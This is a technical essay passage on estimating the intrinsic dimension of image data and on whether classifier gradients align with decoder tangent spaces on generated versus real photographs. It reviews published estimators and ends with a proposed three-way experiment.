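Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on pictures of dogs from BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. When they let only ten of its code numbers vary, the estimate settled at about 10. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) applied the same estimator to a BigGAN and got 22 with all 120 code numbers free and 3 with only one free. Some of the 120 numbers may have little effect, so the true dimension could be lower than 120, but the estimator probably underestimates high dimensions considerably. If its ImageNet estimate is too low by the same ratio, 120 to 22, the baseline is 0.03 to 0.04.

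The error in estimated dimension can be far larger. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested several methods on synthetic surfaces in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. One method estimates dimension from the main directions of spread among 200 nearest neighbours. For a flat surface of 900 dimensions, its estimate was about nine, an error of 891.

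### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion model can be used to estimate the dimension of the data without using neighbours. Close to the data surface, the score (the gradient of the log-density of noisy images) points back towards the surface, along normal directions. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) collects the scores at many slightly noisy copies of one image, counts the independent directions among them and subtracts that number from $d$. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this method gives estimates of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

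*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used a different formula based on the score and estimated an average dimension of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Its automatic procedure stopped giving sensible values when the diffusion model's architecture changed. On Osada's mixture of curved surfaces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, the formula had an average error of 1,241. More generally, *Energy Matching* (2025) notes that diffusion models do not learn the score at zero noise, so estimates on the surface itself become unreliable.

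Osada's own method had an average error of 5 on the same mixture. It uses the second derivatives of the log-density. Suppose all the images of three pixels lie along the $x_1$ axis, and we add noise with standard deviation 0.1. The log-density then falls off the axis as

$$-\frac{x_2^2 + x_3^2}{2 \times 0.1^2},$$

so its second derivative is $-100$ in each of the two normal directions and close to 0 along the axis. Counting the near-zero values gives the dimension. The directions that belong to them are the tangent directions, so in principle the method could supply a tangent space for a photograph without an autoencoder. Osada computes only the count, and on photographs uses it only to rank images from simple to complex. Tempczyk et al. (2026), in *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, warn that accuracy on simple surfaces does not carry over to other kinds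 of data.

This uncertainty could invalidate every comparison of a real-image gradient with chance. For 28×28 digits, the chance baseline is 0.13 if the dimension is 13 and 0.41 if it is 130. The standard classifier on MNIST32 had a tangent fraction three times its baseline. No gradient could reach that ratio with a baseline of 0.41, because a tangent fraction cannot exceed 1.

### Texture, and dimension that depends on scale

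A single number for the dimension may be the wrong thing to look for. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured an effective dimension for each image separately. Add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image $x$ to get $y$, and let $\hat x(y)$ be the best possible denoised version. The effective dimension is

$$k_{\text{eff}}(x,\sigma) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x(y)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

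On a flat $k$-dimensional surface, the best denoiser removes all the noise perpendicular to the surface. It can't remove the noise along the surface, because that noise turns one possible image into another. The remaining error is $k\sigma^2$, so its ratio to $\sigma^2$ is $k$.

They trained their model on greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64×64 pixels, so $d = 4096$. Across a wide range of noise levels, up to a standard deviation of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the photographs' dimensions covered almost the whole range from very low to nearly 4,096. Small objects on blank backgrounds had low dimensions, and dense textures had dimensions near the maximum. Rounding of the pixel values makes the results doubtful below a standard deviation of about 0.003, but the spread remains above that level. Osada's ranking is consistent with this, with smooth backgrounds at one end and fine texture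 at the other.

The random baseline for a photograph of this size is 0.16 if 100 directions are free and 0.92 if 3,500 are. At the higher baseline, a tangent fraction can hardly distinguish one gradient from another. An average over a dataset would mix the two cases.

A decoder with a short code also has to leave out texture. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Bordt and colleagues had 144 code numbers and so at most 144 tangent directions. If the grass in a photograph can vary in 1,000 independent ways, the calculation must treat at least 856 of them as normal to the manifold. This casts doubt on the finding that adversarial training turns gradients towards the manifold on real images, since a network that merely stops responding to texture would also get a higher tangent fraction from such a decoder. The objection doesn't apply to the MNIST32 result, because those digits contain no texture beyond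 what the decoder draws.

### One surface or several

Brown and colleagues argue that image datasets lie on several separate surfaces, not one. You can bend any handwritten 2 gradually into any other 2, but on the way from a 2 to an 8 you will probably pass through shapes that are neither. They also prove that a continuous generator with a connected set of codes cannot produce disconnected surfaces. (Their Proposition 1 rests on the fact that a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set.)

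This gave them an indirect test. If the classes are separate, one generator per class should beat a single generator for all of them. They compared the two using the same amount of computation, and added a control that divided the images into random groups. The table gives the FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Generators | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
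|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |

Separate generators did clearly better on three datasets. On SVHN the random groups did best, though the figure for classes varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. Even the clear improvements don't prove there are gaps between classes, because two classes connected by a thin region of rare images would also be easier to model separately. Brown and colleagues say that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may overlap.

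The evidence that dimension varies is stronger. Brown and colleagues' estimates differed widely between classes on every dataset except SVHN. Their estimator is biased, but the bias would have to differ between classes to explain this variation. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also found varied dimensions, using a diffusion model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites Brown and colleagues as the main evidence that the data lie on several surfaces.

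If real 3s and 8s lie on separate surfaces, a tangent fraction of 1 may not be ideal. A good classifier of real digits should then have some normal gradient, as on the concentric spheres, and pushing its tangent fraction towards 1 could make it worse.

MNIST32 cannot reveal this because it comes from one decoder with normally distributed codes, so by Proposition 1 its surface is connected. Filtering doesn't cut the surface. The filter keeps each image with probability $p^2$, where $p$ is the labelling network's highest probability. With ten digits, $p$ is never below 0.1, so every image, including those on the bridges between digits, has at least a 1% chance of being kept.

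A simpler problem is that digits with different dimensions have different chance baselines. With 66 dimensions for a 1 and 152 for a 9, the baselines in 784 pixels would be 0.29 and 0.44, so a tangent fraction of 0.35 would be above chance for a 1 but below chance for a 9. A decoder with a fixed code length gives both digits the same baseline.

### What low curvature means

Bordt and colleagues cite *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) as evidence that generated surfaces have low curvature. In that paper, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher trained variational autoencoders with 32-number codes on celebrity faces and on SVHN. They found that a straight line between two codes gave nearly the shortest path on the surface between the two images, and concluded that the surfaces have almost no curvature.

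But they measured intrinsic curvature, which depends only on distances along the surface, and they warn that a surface without it need not be linear. A curve has zero intrinsic curvature however sharply it bends. A sheet of paper rolled into a cylinder also has zero, because rolling doesn't change distances along the paper, but its tangent plane turns as you go round. On a cylinder of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.5 perpendicular to the axis ends at a distance of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$ from the axis, which is 0.12 off the surface.

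Shao and colleagues' result supports smooth interpolation between codes, but it gives little information about how far a step along the tangent stays on the surface. The angle between the tangent spaces at two nearby codes would be a more useful measurement, and anyone with the decoder could compute it from the decoder's Jacobian.

If the manifold of real images curves more sharply than that of generated ones, the link between the tangent fraction and off-manifold robustness, which holds for small noise, will hold over a shorter distance for photographs. This would affect experiments that infer the gradient's direction from visible perturbations, but not a tangent fraction measured at a single image.

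### Learning curves on generated and real images

Pope and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on generated and real images. The generated images were 32×32 BigGAN pictures of two dog breeds, basenji and beagle, made by varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 latent dimensions. The more dimensions varied, the more training images the network needed to reach a given test error. When they kept 128 dimensions free and resized the pictures to sizes from 16×16 to 256×256, the number of training images needed barely changed.

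Pope and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all at 32×32 pixels. As with the dog images, the datasets with higher estimated dimension generally needed more training images. However, some of the curves crossed with few of them, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimated dimensions would suggest. The researchers conclude that dimension matters for real images but is not the only factor.

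Generated images therefore reproduce the broad pattern of how hard real images are to learn. This is weak evidence about gradients, because classifiers with identical learning curves can have different gradients, as the two on the three-pixel wire do. In a milder example from the resizing experiments, enlarging the BigGAN images hardly changed how many training images a network needed, whereas enlarging MNIST32 lowered every tangent fraction.

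Another experiment from Pope and colleagues suggests a way to add known tangent directions to a dataset of real photographs. To raise the dataset's dimension, they added random noise to each image, drawn from a cube that spans a fixed set of random directions in pixel space. Those directions are tangent to the new data manifold, whatever its shape in other directions. They are also unrelated to the label, so a good classifier's output should barely change along them if the noise is strong. Measuring the gradient along them would help to distinguish the two hypotheses about readable gradients, since the noise directions belong to the data manifold but not to the part of the image that carries the label. Pope and colleagues used these images to study generalisation, not gradients.

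### One network for the data and the tangent space

In MNIST32, the same decoder generates the images and defines which directions count as tangent. This makes the tangent space exact, but any quirk of the decoder affects both the images and the tangent directions.

Suppose a decoder for images of two pixels always makes the pixels equal, so its tangent direction is $(1,1)$. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights and trains on this decoder's images ends with equal weights, since every update is a multiple of $(1,1)$. Its tangent fraction is 1. Now suppose that in the real images the two pixels vary independently and only the first carries the label. A good classifier trained on those has the gradient $(1,0)$, and measured against the same decoder its tangent fraction is

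$$\frac{(1,0)\cdot(1,1)}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71.$$

The random baseline for one dimension out of two is also 0.71, so a perfectly correct gradient scores no better than chance, while the classifier that learned the decoder's quirk gets a perfect score.

A high fraction is not automatic despite the circularity. The standard classifier on MNIST32 reached only 0.31, and the gap between 0.31 and 0.68 is a real difference between two classifiers of the same images. But the circularity makes it less certain that these results extend to photographs. The CIFAR-10 results of Bordt and colleagues have the same problem, because they trained the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions. Training on the original photographs avoids it, but then the decoder's tangent space is only an estimate, and errors in that estimate may cause a low fraction.

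### A three-way test

An experiment could separate these explanations by training one architecture three times, with the same number of images and the same schedule, and measuring all three classifiers against the same decoder.

| Training images | On the decoder's surface? | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No | Original |
| Reconstructions of those photographs | Yes | Original |
| New samples from the decoder | Yes | From a labelling network |

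The gradients of all three classifiers should be computed at the same held-out reconstructions, where the decoder's tangent space is exact for its own surface. The classifiers trained on photographs and on reconstructions have the same scenes and labels, so any difference between them must come from what the autoencoder removed or altered. The classifiers trained on reconstructions and on samples both use images on the surface, so a difference between those two comes from the choice of codes or from the labels. If the fractions were 0.12 for photographs, 0.30 for reconstructions and 0.31 for samples, with a baseline of 0.10, the alignment on generated images would be largely a product of the autoencoder. Three similar values would be good evidence that results on generated images transfer to photographs. Repeating the comparison with adversarial training would show whether its large effect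 on MNIST32 also occurs on photographs.

Experiments should address the circularity by also computing tangent spaces from a second decoder trained on different photographs. If gradients align with the first decoder's tangent spaces but not the second's, the alignment comes from the first decoder and not from the images. Guth and colleagues ran a similar test for densities. They trained two models on separate halves of their data, and with 100,000 images in each half, the two models assigned almost the same probability to any given image.

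The generated samples also need to be checked for copies of training images, which the generator may have memorised. Osada found that a diffusion model's near-copies of CIFAR-10 photographs had unusually low estimated dimension. When a near-copy was paired at random with an ordinary sample of similar visual complexity, the near-copy had the lower estimate 99.87% of the time. Tangent spaces at such images would lack some directions in which real photographs vary.

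The test also needs a decoder with a fairly short code, or every fraction will be close to 1.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Bordt and colleagues used samples for digits and reconstructions for CIFAR-10, so their results do not compare samples with reconstructions on the same kind of image. Srinivas and colleagues and Peng and colleagues trained on photographs, but each group used a different autoencoder and a different measure of success. Lin and colleagues came closest in one respect by training on reconstructions and testing on the original photographs, but they measured accuracy, not the direction of the gradients. The full test would need little new work for digits, because the recipe for MNIST32 starts from real digits and reconstructs them before generating samples, so all three training sets are available once the decoder is trained.
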